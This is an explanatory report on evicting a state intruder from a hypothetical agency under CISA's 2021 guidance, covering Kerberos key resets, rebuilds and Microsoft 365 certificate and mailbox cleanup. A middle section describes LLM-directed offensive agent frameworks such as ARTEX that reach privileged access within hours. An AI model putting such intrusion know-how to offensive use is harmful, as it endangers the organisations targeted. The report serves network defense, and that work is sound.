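Suppose the Rivers Bureau completes its eviction in July and finds the SVR in a mailbox in October. If the SVR logged in with an application key added in 2020, the bureau missed a foothold and would have done better to search longer or replace every application's keys. If the SVR got in with a password it guessed in September, the July eviction may have been complete, and more searching beforehand would have made no difference. If the bureau no longer has the records to tell which happened, the case isn't evidence about when to evict an intruder.

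When CISA (2021) released the guidance, it said the purpose was to help organizations "reduce the likelihood" that an intruder retains a foothold. This claim covers only missed footholds, and it doesn't guarantee that none will remain.

### What each week of waiting buys

The harm from waiting can be roughly compared, in numbers, with the harm from a failed eviction. CISA says incomplete removal creates a substantial risk of long-term undetected activity, with further loss of sensitive data and public trust. Suppose a failed eviction at the Rivers Bureau gives the SVR another 40 weeks of access before anyone notices.

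Take the earlier illustration in which resets deal with 14 of the 20 footholds whether or not anyone has found them, which leaves six for the investigators. Let $q$ be their chance of finding each of the six after $t$ weeks of searching, independently of the others. The number of further weeks of access that the bureau should expect is

$$A = t + 40(1 - q^6)$$

The SVR has access for the $t$ weeks of the search in any case, and for 40 more if the investigators miss anything. With invented values for how $q$ improves over time, the results are:

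| Weeks of searching | Chance of finding each foothold | Chance that none remains | Expected further weeks of access |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 2% | 39.4 |
| 1 | 80% | 26% | 30.5 |
| 4 | 95% | 74% | 14.6 |
| 8 | 97% | 83% | 14.7 |

The first four weeks of searching are clearly worthwhile. They give the SVR another month to steal mail but prevent more than half a year of theft on average. The next four weeks raise the chance of success by about another ten percentage points but don't reduce the total theft, because the SVR reads mail throughout. The argument therefore supports waiting for a good search but not for a complete one. An agency that keeps finding a little more each week could keep postponing the eviction indefinitely, which CISA's deadline of 16 July guarded against.

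An agency willing to reset whole classes of credentials, including ones that nobody suspects, can also act after a shorter search. If the bureau had to find all 20 footholds individually, extending the search from four weeks to eight would be worthwhile, because it would reduce the intruder's expected access from 29.7 weeks to 26.2. With the resets, the longer search isn't worth the delay.

The calculation leaves out the disruption of repeating the operation, which would mean another three to five days offline and another round of resets. Including it would favor searching somewhat longer. The calculation also treats every week of access as equally harmful. This may overstate the harm of waiting when the SVR has been reading mail for a year, since it already has the old messages and each extra week gives it only the new ones. The assumption is badly wrong for a thief after one database, because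 nearly all the harm comes on the day of the theft.

### CISA's order to act at once

The most obvious objection to waiting is that the intruder keeps stealing data in the meantime. The objection is stronger when the theft could harm people outside the organization. If the Rivers Bureau's mailboxes hold the names of confidential informants, four more weeks of access may harm those informants, who had no say in the decision to wait.

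CISA itself has not always waited to remove intruders. In September 2020 it joined four other countries in warning against acting before saving evidence, but its December directive required agencies to disconnect Orion immediately, whether or not they had copied the server's memory. They also had to remove every intruder account and foothold they could identify, although nobody had yet searched the networks properly.

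CISA later softened the rule on disconnecting in its answers to common questions. "Disconnected" meant off the network but still powered on, if the agency could copy the machine's memory or was looking for a company that could. Otherwise, the agency had to switch the machine off, which erases the memory. CISA accepted that loss of evidence to close the backdoor quickly.

CISA had good reasons to order agencies to disconnect Orion. The campaign had just become public, so the SVR learned little from the disconnections that it couldn't learn from the news. The backdoor was the same everywhere, and any agency could close it in a few minutes without an investigation. CISA also knew of no other remedy at the time. The order to remove accounts and footholds as agencies identified them is harder to defend, because the removals showed the SVR what each agency had found, and the order came before the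 agencies knew how far the SVR had spread.

Disconnecting Orion was a form of containment, meant to limit what the intruder could do immediately, whereas the eviction guidance was meant to end its access. Much of the apparent conflict between the two policies disappears if an agency plans for both, quickly containing the parts it understands and taking longer to remove the rest completely. Containment can still warn the intruder, however, because the intruder can usually see it.

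### Intruders who finish within hours

The argument for waiting depends on the intruder being patient, and in 2026 American agencies faced many that were not. CISA's alert of 30 November 2026, *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks*, covers attack tools in which a large language model directs software agents through stages of an intrusion. CISA had responded to numerous incidents involving these tools, including at civilian federal agencies. MeriTalk, a government technology publication, points out that CISA did not say how many.

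According to CISA, these tools exploit the same weaknesses with the same techniques as before. They let attackers work faster and against more targets. The best-known is ARTEX, an open-source tool for testing a network's defenses that appeared in July 2026. In a notice of 13 November, the FBI said that some intrusions had gone from first targeting to privileged access in under three hours, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX*. Attacks on South Korean financial institutions had exposed the personal data of about 67,000 people. ARTEX generates heavy traffic that may trigger alerts, but its speed leaves defenders little time to coordinate a response.

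John Harmon of Elastic, which sells security software, told MeriTalk that in his company's research, attackers used stolen credentials an average of eight minutes after the first infection. Elastic has a commercial interest in such figures, and the FBI's figure of three hours describes only some cases. But even three hours is far shorter than any search like CISA's pre-eviction phase, which took agencies weeks.

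Piecemeal removal works no better against tools this fast. An automated intruder can still hold several footholds, and it can probably replace a lost one sooner than a human team could. Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* lists the agents' adaptability as one reason they are hard to defend against. If the Rivers Bureau disabled a single account, the software might be using another almost immediately. Waiting, however, becomes more dangerous. When an intruder can take everything in an afternoon, a four-week search ends too late to protect anything, so the bureau has to isolate whole parts of its network straight away and investigate afterwards.

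That order of work is more practical because the intruder is easier to detect. Help Net Security reports that, for now, these tools sacrifice stealth for speed. An investigator who arrives after the network is offline may find many more traces than the SVR would have left, and has less to gain from watching the intruder covertly. Help Net Security also reports that both state-sponsored groups and extortion gangs use the tools, so an agency can't assume that a foreign intelligence service will always be slow.

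### Deciding in advance who may act

Quick containment requires someone with the authority to order it. Florian Roth of the security company Nextron Systems told Help Net Security that an alert can arrive in seconds, but the decision to take a working system offline can still take an hour. In the November alert, CISA therefore urges organizations to designate "authorized users to perform preapproved and tested containment actions" during an incident. The FBI gives similar advice in a 90-day campaign that began the same day. According to MeriTalk's *FBI Launches 90-Day Countershift Cyber Defense Campaign*, the campaign asks organizations to decide who can act in an emergency, and to know what the keys used by their software can access and how to disable any that are stolen.

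The advice about software keys would have helped the Rivers Bureau by giving it a list of every application's keys and a tested way of replacing them. The bureau could then have cancelled the archiver's second key along with all the others in a single evening. Without the list, it can't tell which applications will stop working until they do.

CISA also asks organizations to practice collecting evidence, including copies of memory and disks, so that they can do it rapidly. This eases the dilemma of December 2020, when agencies without forensic skills had to give up the evidence to close the backdoor. An agency that can copy a server's memory in minutes loses very little by acting quickly. In its notice on ARTEX, reported in Vietnamese by Soha's *FBI cảnh báo tin tặc lợi dụng công cụ AI ARTEX*, the FBI similarly advises organizations to preserve logs and technical evidence without delaying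 urgent containment, and to revoke stolen credentials once the evidence is safe.

Opinions differ on how far to remove people from the decision. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, lists approval chains that require a human signature among defenders' hardest gaps, and wants leaders to decide what they can delegate to software agents. Harmon also favors automation, but with human oversight of critical decisions. A person may approve the disconnection an hour too late, but an automatic system may disconnect a working service because of a false alarm.

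Authority to disconnect systems is of limited use to someone who doesn't know which ones are safe to switch off. Harry Thomas of the security company Frenos gives the example of a small water utility, where whoever receives an alert at two in the morning may have to work out what they can disconnect without interrupting the water supply. Zurier (2026) reports his comments in *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks*, along with proposals that the government pay for shared round-the-clock monitoring and regional response teams. CISA noted the same difficulty for federal agencies in 2021, warning that an agency must understand its internal and external connections to disconnect from the internet.

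### When to wait and when to act

Waiting is the better policy against an intruder who has been inside for a long time, holds administrator credentials, takes information steadily and doesn't know what the defenders have found. This holds only while the defenders keep finding enough new evidence to justify the delay. The intruder in a typical Category 3 network in early 2021 fits most of this description, except that the defenders' findings were not secret.

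Acting immediately is better when the intruder is destroying data or preparing to, can take what it wants within hours, or has a single foothold that the defenders fully understand. It is also better when the intruder has clearly realized that it is under investigation, since secrecy then protects very little. In that case, the defenders should still remove as much of the intruder's access as they can in one operation, because a partial eviction has the drawbacks of acting early and still leaves the intruder in the network.

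Ransomware can make the choice hard. The five national authorities cite it as a reason to avoid alerting an intruder, who might set it off in response. But an intruder who already has ransomware in place may set it off anyway, and the defenders rarely know when. They should probably disconnect the affected machines if they can do so before the intruder can react, but disconnecting only some of them may trigger the attack on the rest.

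An agency can also begin by waiting and decide in advance what would make it stop waiting. The Rivers Bureau plans a four-week search and lists three events that would end it early: someone tampers with the backups, large amounts of data start leaving the personnel database, or a message in the old mail system shows that the SVR knows about the investigation. If any of these happens, the duty officer may disconnect the network without calling the director first. The bureau's engineers then spend a weekend testing the disconnection and find that it would also cut off the badge readers on the front doors.

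## Disconnecting and rebuilding the on-premises network

The Rivers Bureau's badge readers check every card with a contractor's server over the internet, so the bureau has to post guards at the doors with a printed staff list before it can go offline. While tracing the readers' cables, its engineers find a separate maintenance line the contractor installed. The line bypasses the bureau's firewall, so blocking all traffic at the firewall would not have disconnected it.

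CISA says that eviction will keep an agency's network off the internet for three to five days, and that the agency should complete the eleven steps "fully and in the order listed". Nine of the steps concern the on-premises network, step 9 cleans the Microsoft 365 tenant, and step 11 checks the work. CISA explains the order in only a few places, so readers have to infer the rest from how each step depends on earlier ones.

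### Severing the connection

Step 1 is to disconnect the network from the internet. An outside intruder then can't send commands to compromised machines, log in with stolen passwords or receive data that malware collects. Disconnecting isolates the network but doesn't remove anything the intruder left on it.

The SVR can't restore what the bureau removes, so the bureau can carry out the steps one after another over several days, as long as the network has no outside connection left and nothing inside it automatically undoes the work.

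Microsoft (2021) analyzed GoldMax and Sibot, two programs that the SVR had used on some victims' networks in August and September 2020. Both had escaped detection early in the response. GoldMax ran as a scheduled task named after software already on the machine. Each time it started, it compared the computer's clock with an activation date in its settings and quit if that date was still in the future. Every copy that Microsoft examined initially had no activation date, but the SVR could set one remotely.

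Isolating the network interrupts GoldMax and Sibot but does not remove them. If the SVR had set GoldMax's activation date to 1 August on one of the bureau's servers, the program would not contact its command server during an eviction in early July. It would start doing so a few weeks after the bureau had reconnected. One version of Sibot runs daily and tries to download a program from a hacked website. In an isolated network the download fails, but the task runs again the next day.

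Neither program can do much without its server, and Microsoft does not describe either one as doing damage when it loses contact. Malware that recorded and stored new passwords would be more dangerous during an eviction, because it would need no commands until the network was reconnected.

Forgotten links, such as the contractor's maintenance line or an employee's laptop at home, can undermine the other condition. The laptop stays on the internet after its connection to the office is cut, so the SVR can keep controlling it.

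Disconnecting from the internet can also cut links needed for the eviction. The bureau's field office connects to headquarters through an encrypted tunnel across the internet. Without the tunnel, the field office's domain controller would receive none of the changes made at headquarters. The bureau therefore retires that controller beforehand and brings the office's 40 computers to headquarters by van.

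### Taking only part of the network offline

CISA allows an exception to full disconnection. An agency may leave its uncompromised machines online if it can "authoritatively and comprehensively" identify the compromised machines, accounts and systems that connect to the internet, and can take those offline without affecting the rest. This still interrupts the intruder's command and control, while more of the agency keeps working.

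The word "comprehensively" means the list must be complete, and CISA warns alongside this exception that an intruder's use of stolen credentials will often look like ordinary work. The parts of an agency that would be easiest to clear, such as the bureau's training college, don't need the exception because CISA already counts them as separate networks.

An agency might qualify if the credentials on its Orion server could only read status information and complete traffic records showed that the SVR never got beyond that server. The Rivers Bureau does not qualify, because Orion's account had logged in to its domain controllers.

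A missed foothold would also do more harm here than it normally does. If one compromised machine stays online, the SVR can still get into the network while defenders replace keys slowly because they believe nobody can interfere.

### Replacing the krbtgt key twice

Step 2 is to reset krbtgt, the account whose key an intruder can use to forge a login ticket for any user. CISA requires two resets, with the second starting only after the first has finished.

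One reset is not enough because a domain controller stores both the current krbtgt password and the one before it. It checks tickets against both, as *Active Directory Security Tip #8*, a note for administrators, explains. This spares honest users, since everyone who logged in that morning holds a ticket made with the old key. It also spares the intruder. Shaikh and Garg, two Microsoft engineers, go through what remains valid at each point:

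| Moment | Current key | Previous key | Tickets forged with the stolen key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the resets | Stolen key | An earlier key, if any | Accepted |
| After one reset | Key 1 | Stolen key | Accepted |
| After two resets | Key 2 | Key 1 | Refused |

The reset takes a minute. An administrator opens the account and types any new password. According to Microsoft's *Active Directory Forest Recovery*, the system ignores that password and generates a strong one. A keylogger would therefore not capture the account's actual password.

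Microsoft requires a wait of ten hours between the resets, which is the default maximum lifetime of a ticket, or longer if the organization has lengthened that lifetime. If the bureau makes the first reset at 8 p.m., the last legitimate ticket made with the stolen key expires by 6 a.m. From then on, every legitimate ticket is made with key 1, which the controllers will still accept after the second reset. If the bureau waited only two hours, people who had logged in shortly before 8 p.m. would hold tickets that no controller accepted.

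Only the second reset stops the SVR's forged tickets. Waiting for them to expire would not work, because whoever forges a ticket also sets its expiry time.

Replication is another reason to wait between the two resets. The bureau has several domain controllers, and a reset takes effect on one of them first. The others keep accepting tickets forged with the stolen key until they copy the change. CISA's *Reset Kerberos Ticket Granting Ticket (KRBTGT) Password Twice* (2025) tells administrators to check that replication is healthy before they start and to let the first reset reach every controller before the second.

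Ten hours is normally enough for the new key to reach every writable domain controller, but a controller that has stopped copying changes will keep the stolen key however long the bureau waits. The bureau therefore needs to check each one, and Microsoft has published a script that does this.

The *KRBTGT Password Reset Guide* from FRSecure, a security consultancy, describes a faster method, in which administrators change the password twice in rapid succession, before replication finishes. This cancels every ticket at once, but it forces administrators to restart application servers and risks leaving the controllers out of sync. FRSecure advises against it under any circumstances. The faster method would be tempting if the SVR were using forged tickets at that moment, but the SVR can't use them while the network is offline, so the bureau can wait until morning for the second change.

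Administrators can also easily leave the reset incomplete. Each domain has its own krbtgt account, and so does each read-only domain controller, which some organizations place in less secure offices. Microsoft's standard procedure does not cover the read-only controllers' accounts. Shaikh and Garg describe another account, krbtgt_AzureAD, which holds a key for Microsoft's cloud login service and needs a different command. CISA's 2021 instructions mention only krbtgt.

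Some disruption is likely even if the resets go well. Shaikh and Garg have seen non-Windows machines fail to get new tickets until their existing ones expired. They also warn that the bureau could no longer restore a single domain controller from an old backup, because its key would not match those of the other controllers. The bureau would have to install a new controller instead.

Resetting the krbtgt password twice makes older backups of a domain controller useless for forging tickets. Most organizations rarely change this password, and *Active Directory Security Tip #8* points out that a thief could use a 15-year-old backup if the key in it were still valid. CISA warns that outdated encryption may cause replication problems in a domain that has never reset the account.

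CISA's May guidance puts the krbtgt resets second, before the removal of malware, and that order is open to question. Malware still on a domain controller could copy both new keys as soon as they exist and send them to the SVR when the network reconnects. Shaikh and Garg say that Microsoft's recovery teams reset krbtgt after making sure that all back doors are closed, and CISA's directive of December 2020 also placed the reset after the removal of known footholds.

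The resets probably come early because replication can take many hours in a large directory, and other work can continue in the meantime. In December, when the rest of the network was still online, an early reset could have exposed the new key to the SVR immediately. Isolation removes that immediate danger, but a copied key could still be used later. CISA does not ask for two more resets after the agency has rebuilt its machines, which would make any copied keys useless but require another ten-hour gap.

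CISA's *Eviction Strategies Tool Released* (2025) announced a web application that builds an eviction plan for a particular intrusion from a database of separate countermeasures. CISA's entry for the krbtgt reset covers preparation and the wait between resets, but not whether the reset should come before or after removing malware.

### Malware, routers and login devices

In step 3, while the krbtgt resets replicate, the agency removes the malware it found during pre-eviction. This matters most on machines that the agency will not rebuild later, because no other step is sure to remove malware from their disks.

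Step 4 covers the routers, switches and firewalls that Orion managed. The agency compares the software running on each device with a fingerprint published by the manufacturer. If possible, it also loads a fresh copy and restarts the device. This is the stronger measure because altered software could report a false fingerprint. The agency must download these copies before it disconnects, along with everything else it will install during the week.

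CISA says step 4 has to wait until step 2 is complete because restarting a router while the domain controllers are still copying the new krbtgt key could interrupt the reset. A probable reason for doing step 4 before changing passwords is that an intruder who controls a router may be able to observe or redirect traffic between two clean machines.

In step 5 the agency audits the devices that employees use as a second login check, especially for remote access. CISA calls these devices tokens, meaning phones or code generators rather than SAML tokens. The agency removes any that look suspicious or nobody can account for. If the SVR has registered a phone in Maria's name, it already has one of the two things it needs to log in as her, and changing her password would not take that away.

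### Which machines to rebuild

Reimaging a computer means wiping its disk and installing a clean copy of the operating system. CISA gives agencies a test for deciding which computers need it in step 6:

- If a known action of the intruder altered the machine, the agency should reimage it.
- If the intruder accessed data on the machine but there is no sign of any alteration, reimaging may be unnecessary.

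On one of the bureau's file servers, the SVR ran a renamed copy of AdFind and created a scheduled task, so the bureau reimages the server. On Maria's computer, somebody used the help desk's account to copy a few documents and apparently did nothing else. The bureau can leave her computer as it is, but still has to treat every credential that was on it as stolen.

The bureau would be wise to reimage the print server too, although a literal reading of the test would let the bureau keep it as it is, because it shows no sign of alteration. The SVR logged in to the server in July 2020, and the bureau has no records of what happened there before October. The SVR is known to have restored files it replaced and changed the dates on others, so without those records, the lack of visible changes is very weak evidence that the server wasn't altered.

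The clean copy needs to come from somewhere the SVR could not reach. The bureau keeps its standard Windows installation on a file server that Orion's account could open, so the SVR might have added something to the installation. In the December directive, CISA told agencies to rebuild from trusted sources. In January, it told them to label and isolate backups of the affected Orion versions so that nobody restored the malicious code by accident.

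A reimaged domain controller copies the directory from the other controllers, including any accounts the SVR created, so reimaging does not clean the directory. Removing those accounts is part of the next step.

### New administrators, then new passwords

Step 7 is to regain control of Active Directory and ADFS. CISA advises starting with the changes that are easiest to make and carry little risk to operations. The affected agency deletes accounts it doesn't need and reduces the rights of the rest, starting with those that Orion used. Administrators get separate accounts for separate tasks, each with multi-factor authentication. They also get privileged access workstations, which are computers they use only for administration.

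Every Windows computer also has a local administrator account that works without the directory. When technicians install the same copy of Windows on hundreds of machines, they can give those accounts the same password, and anyone who steals it from one machine can log in to the others. Microsoft's Local Administrator Password Solution (LAPS) sets a different password on each machine. CISA notes that administrators have to change these passwords after cloning machines, so this part of step 7 fixes a weakness that step 6 can introduce.

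The agency waits until step 8 to "rotate all the secrets", which means replacing every password and key on CISA's list. Stolen passwords are among the SVR's most useful ways of getting in, but resetting them earlier could give the SVR the new ones too. Suppose Maria's computer contains an undiscovered program that records her typing, and she chooses a new password on that computer. The program stores the password and sends it to the SVR when the bureau reconnects.

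If the same mistake involved an administrator's password, the bureau could lose its whole directory. Rebuilding machines first and giving administrators clean workstations makes this much less likely. It does not protect users whose computers passed the reimaging test with malware still on them, so every machine the bureau doesn't reimage in step 6 makes step 8 a little less reliable.

CISA's list begins with administrators and the accounts that programs use, then extends to every account in the directory and to several that are outside it. Some are easy to forget:

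- The recovery account on each domain controller has its own password, for emergencies in which the directory doesn't work.
- Employees who log in with a smartcard never type a password, but Windows still holds a scrambled form of one for them. An intruder who copies it can log in without the card.
- Routers and switches share keys with one another and with the tools that manage them.

The agency also replaces the secrets behind its second login check, which removing registered phones in step 5 does not change. CISA's December alert describes a case that the security company Volexity observed. The intruder had stolen a secret key that an organization used for its login checks, and used it to make a browser cookie that bypassed the check on the organization's webmail. An audit of phones would not have found this attack because it involved no suspicious phone.

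Program accounts need especially long passwords because of a technique called kerberoasting. Any network user can request a ticket for a service, and part of that ticket is encrypted with a key made from the service account's password. An intruder can copy the ticket and guess passwords against it indefinitely. CISA recommends passwords of more than 25 random characters. Changing the password before the SVR guesses it makes any ticket the SVR copied in 2020 useless for logging in.

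Changing so many secrets is bound to break something. CISA tells agencies to watch for failed logins after they change the credentials for network devices. A failure may come from a forgotten backup program that still has the old password, or from malware trying to use a stolen one.

### Restarting everything

In step 10, after cleaning the Microsoft 365 tenant, the agency clears the DNS cache on all its machines. The cache holds the addresses a machine has recently looked up. CISA gives no reason for clearing it, but a leftover entry could presumably send a clean machine to an address that the SVR had supplied.

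Each Windows computer in the directory has its own account and password, and anyone who discovers the password may be able to log in as that computer. By default, the computer replaces the password every 30 days. CISA tells agencies to shorten this interval to two or three days during the eviction.

Singh (2009) explains in *Machine Account Password Process* why an agency cannot leave machine account passwords to expire. The computer, not the domain controller, starts the change, and Active Directory sets no expiry date for the password. When the computer starts up, it checks the password's age and changes the password if it is over the age limit. Otherwise, it checks again when the password reaches that limit.

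The restart that ends step 10 therefore speeds up the change. Suppose the bureau has 3,000 Windows computers whose passwords were last changed at times spread evenly over the previous 30 days, and it sets the limit to two days. After the restart, about 2,800 computers have passwords older than the limit and replace them immediately. The other 200 replace theirs over the next two days. If the bureau had shortened the limit on the first evening, infected computers would have created new passwords that the malware could steal.

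CISA's guidance is to restore the 30-day limit afterwards. Microsoft's *Domain member* page on this setting recommends about 30 days because more frequent changes put extra load on domain controllers.

A restart also stops malware that exists only in memory, and it makes each computer request new tickets. None of this affects a computer that is switched off. Singh gives the example of a machine that has been off for three months. When it starts again, its old password still works, and it can rejoin the network.

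Such a laptop brings back much of what the bureau has just removed. Any malware on its disk is still there. Its local administrator password may be the one that all the bureau's computers used to share, and the laptop will accept its owner's old password until it contacts a domain controller. If the SVR copied the laptop's machine password in 2020, that password may still work. These risks are why CISA's pre-eviction advice is to leave computers on and isolate any that reconnect late.

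### Five days at the Rivers Bureau

The schedule below is an example with invented numbers. The bureau chooses the weekend of Independence Day, when most of its offices are closed from Saturday to Monday. It has 3,000 Windows computers and 500 network devices, and its investigators have marked 260 computers for reimaging.

| Time in July 2021 | Step | Work |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday 1, 18:00 | 1 | Disconnect, then test the isolation from inside and outside |
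| Thursday, 20:00 | 2 | Make the first krbtgt reset and check every domain controller |
| Thursday night | 3 | Remove known malware |
| Friday, 08:00 | 2 | Make the second krbtgt reset and check again |
| Friday, 10:00 to 20:00 | 4 and 5 | Reload and restart 500 network devices; remove unexplained login devices |
| Friday, 20:00 to Saturday, 22:00 | 6 | Reimage 260 computers, ten an hour |
| Sunday morning | 7 | Set up clean workstations and new administrator accounts |
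| Sunday afternoon and night | 8 | Change all secrets, beginning with administrators |
| Monday, until 18:00 | 9 | Separate and clean the Microsoft 365 tenant |
| Monday, 18:00 | 10 | Clear DNS caches, set the two-day limit and restart everything |
| Monday, 20:00, and Tuesday, 08:00 | Not in CISA's list | Reset krbtgt twice more |
| Tuesday, 10:00 to 18:00 | 11 | Check the work and decide whether to reconnect |

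The bureau uses the full five days, and the plan has little slack. If one domain controller hasn't received the new krbtgt key by Friday morning, the engineers can't start restarting routers, and every later step is delayed. Hiring more people would not shorten the ten-hour wait. On Tuesday the engineers also have to reset about 200 machine passwords by command, since some might otherwise not change until Wednesday evening.

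Reimaging time could grow the most. If the print server's missing records led the bureau to distrust 1,000 machines instead of 260, step 6 alone would take the technicians 100 hours. Rebuilding all 3,000 would take them twelve and a half days without a break.

CISA doesn't explain how it arrived at three to five days. The figure seems to depend on either the test showing that most computers don't need reimaging or the agency having many technicians available. It is hard to reconcile with CISA's statement that a full rebuild is in many cases the safest action. An agency that took that advice literally would either stay offline much longer or reconnect before finishing the rebuild.

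By Tuesday afternoon, the bureau has accounted for 2,953 of its 3,000 computers. The other 47 are mostly laptops belonging to people on leave. Singh notes that an absent computer can reconnect only if its account still exists and is enabled, so the engineers disable all 47 accounts. When the owners return in August, they will have to take their laptops to the help desk before they can log in to the network.

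## Separating and cleaning the Microsoft 365 tenant

By Monday morning, the Rivers Bureau has rebuilt 260 computers and changed every password on CISA's list, but the SVR can still read the director's mail. Microsoft 365 runs on Microsoft's servers, where the bureau's old signing certificate is still valid and the records archiver still has its second key.

CISA covers the tenant in step 9, which has ten parts, most only a sentence or two long. It leaves much of the detail to papers by Microsoft and several security companies. One of these, from Mandiant, then part of FireEye, is *Remediation and Hardening Strategies for Microsoft 365 to Defend Against UNC2452* (Burns, McWhirt and colleagues, 2021). It describes how the SVR moved from on-premises networks into Microsoft 365 and how to reverse each technique. Mandiant later published a longer edition, *Remediation and Hardening Strategies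 for Microsoft 365 to Defend Against APT29*.

### Why the tenant stays compromised

An ADFS server keeps its signing key encrypted in a database, and Active Directory holds the value that decrypts it. Mandiant saw the SVR take both. To forge a token, the SVR also needs the target user's ImmutableID, an identifier that links a person's office account to the matching cloud account. Any logged-in user can look up these identifiers in either directory, so the SVR can copy the key and every user's identifier during a single intrusion. It can then sign tokens for any of those users from anywhere, even if they change their passwords.

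When a token arrives, Microsoft 365 checks its signature, format, expiry time, issuer and ImmutableID, and applies any access rules the tenant has set. It doesn't confirm with the ADFS server that the token came from it. Rebuilding the server therefore doesn't block forged tokens while Microsoft 365 still accepts the old certificate.

The archiver's second key works independently of the certificate. Nobody can read an application's existing key out of Microsoft 365, so an intruder who wants to log in as the application has to add a new one. Mandiant saw the SVR look for applications that could already read mail or files, then add keys to them. The archiver keeps working with its original key, so nothing breaks that would prompt someone to investigate. Microsoft's sign-in log shows the IP address an application logged in from but not which key it used, so the bureau has to tell the SVR's logins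 from the archiver's mainly by their IP addresses.

Forged tokens are even harder to detect. CISA recommends comparing cloud logins with on-premises records, but Mandiant considers this impractical for most organizations. A login may take 24 hours to appear in the cloud log, one login can produce several records on either side, and the systems' clocks may disagree. CISA also lists an unusually long token lifetime as a warning sign, and Mandiant saw the SVR extend lifetimes, but customers can't see them in Microsoft's sign-in logs. An agency should replace the certificate even if it finds no forged tokens, because not finding any is very weak evidence that there were none.

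### Identity providers and administrators

The agency begins step 9 by reviewing which identity providers its tenant accepts. It also turns on more detailed logging and lists the accounts that should have administrator rights, so that later changes are easier to notice.

One extra identity provider is enough to compromise the whole tenant, because Microsoft 365 accepts a token from any federated domain for users in all of the tenant's domains. The SVR can also add a second signing certificate to a genuine domain, which leaves the list of domains unchanged. According to Mandiant, the audit log then records that the domain's settings were changed, but not what changed. Investigators therefore have to inspect the certificates.

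Next, the agency hardens Azure AD Connect, the service that copies accounts and groups from Active Directory to the cloud. Microsoft warns that an intruder can use the service to alter cloud administrators' accounts or groups with administrator rights. Suppose the bureau's help desk group can manage everyone's mailbox. If the SVR adds an account to that group in Active Directory, the service copies the change to the tenant. Mandiant also recommends changing the passwords of the accounts that the service uses, including the one for logging in to the cloud.

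After reviewing its federation arrangements, the agency creates administrator accounts that exist only in the cloud directory. Microsoft recommends that administrators use multifactor authentication and log in to these accounts only from dedicated workstations managed from the cloud. CISA also calls for automatic monitoring for any change to the accounts' rights.

Even a cloud-only administrator account can be vulnerable to a forged token. Mandiant warns that some of these accounts have an ImmutableID despite having no matching on-premises account, so anyone with the token-signing key can log in to them. It recommends deleting and recreating such accounts.

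After securing its administrators' accounts, the agency revokes every login token in the tenant. A refresh token keeps a user logged in without asking for a password, so revoking it forces the user to log in again. If the agency revoked the tokens while the SVR still controlled an administrator's account, the SVR could log in again.

The agency then checks once more that no on-premises account has administrator rights in the tenant. Microsoft warns that accounts can acquire rights through a group inside another group. The bureau's help desk group fails this check, so the bureau removes the group's mailbox rights and gives them to three new cloud-only accounts.

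### What an agency gives up with federation

Microsoft (2020) says the "highest assurance approach" for an organization that has lost control of its signing certificate is to end the trust between the office network and the cloud. Users then become "cloud mastered", meaning the cloud directory holds the authoritative record of each account. CISA repeats this advice, offers an outside identity provider as the alternative, and recommends avoiding federation whenever possible.

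Some agencies may not be free to follow this advice. Microsoft's training page *Examine authentication options in Microsoft 365* lists rules against copying passwords to any cloud as one of the main reasons organizations use ADFS. An agency bound by such a rule would have to get it changed or find a login method that complies. An outside provider may not help, since many are also cloud services.

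The Rivers Bureau has no such rule, but it still loses some convenience. If the cloud no longer takes its accounts from Active Directory, the bureau has to keep two sets of accounts and, when someone leaves, close both of that person's accounts. Maria may have to remember two passwords. The bureau also loses its own record of cloud logins and has to depend on what Microsoft logs.

In return, an intruder who takes over the office network no longer gets access to the cloud tenant as well, and staff can log in to their mail when the office servers are down. For an agency whose signing key the SVR has just stolen, the trade is probably worthwhile. Separation doesn't protect the tenant from someone who steals a cloud administrator's credentials directly, so CISA pairs it with measures to secure administrator accounts.

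Ending federation with Microsoft 365 does not protect other services that trust the same certificate. The bureau's travel site would still accept tokens signed with the stolen key, so the bureau has to replace the certificate there or change how its staff log in.

### Replacing the signing certificate twice

An agency that keeps federation has to replace its token-signing certificate. CISA doesn't mention the certificate in step 8's list of secrets or in step 9, and only links to the Microsoft and Mandiant papers that explain how to replace it. An agency that treated CISA's list as complete could change thousands of passwords and leave the SVR's stolen signing key valid.

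The certificates have to be replaced twice, because Microsoft 365 keeps accepting the previous certificate to give organizations time to update other services. As with the krbtgt key, the second replacement invalidates the stolen one. The certificates don't need a ten-hour wait between replacements, however, and Mandiant recommends doing both in rapid succession.

In Microsoft's version, administrators replace the main certificate immediately, then create a secondary one and send both to the cloud. Finally, they check that the old certificate is no longer listed there and revoke all refresh tokens. They should begin only after they have regained control of the office network and blocked the SVR's access to the certificate, because otherwise the SVR could steal the new one.

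Microsoft warns that ADFS will by default promote the secondary certificate five days after the change. If the bureau makes the change on Monday 5 July and gives its travel site only the first new certificate, travel bookings will work until Saturday 10 July and then fail. Mandiant's commands avoid this by turning off automatic replacement. But certificates that ADFS generates last a year by default, so someone then has to renew them by hand before the following July.

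The ADFS server where administrators run the commands also has to reach Microsoft's service, but the bureau has just cut that connection, and CISA's guidance keeps the network disconnected until the post-eviction phase. The bureau could briefly allow that one server to reach Microsoft's addresses. It could probably also copy the new certificate to a storage device and load it from a clean laptop, since Microsoft 365 needs only the public half.

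### Mailboxes and tenant settings

CISA's instructions for mailboxes are to review those the intruder compromised and remove anything unwelcome. Mandiant describes two changes that are easy to miss.

Every mailbox folder has a setting for a special user called Default, which stands for everyone with an account in the organization. The setting normally grants no access. Mandiant saw intruders use an administrator's account to let Default read the inboxes they wanted, then log in every day as an ordinary user to download new messages. If the SVR has done this to the director's inbox, any employee's password is enough to read it, so changing Maria's password doesn't help if the SVR can guess somebody else's.

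The other change uses the ApplicationImpersonation role, which lets one account act as the owner of any mailbox. Mandiant saw an intruder assign this role under a name similar to those of existing assignments, then return almost daily to collect new mail. Investigators have to list everyone who holds the role, because one assignment can cover the entire tenant and checking individual mailboxes for changes would not reveal it.

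The bureau can't check every folder of several thousand mailboxes in a day. Mandiant suggests checking the inbox and the top-level folder of each mailbox first, then fully examining any suspicious mailboxes. This is quick, but it would miss an intruder who had opened only a subfolder.

CISA recommends two tools for checking the tenant's settings. Hawk, which is free, collects login details and addresses for particular users or the whole tenant. A tool from the security company CrowdStrike lists permissions, mail-forwarding rules and federation settings. The licenses of important users are also worth checking, because Mandiant found that the SVR had removed the advanced auditing license from accounts it targeted, which stopped the detailed logging of access to their mail.

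### What Sparrow looked for

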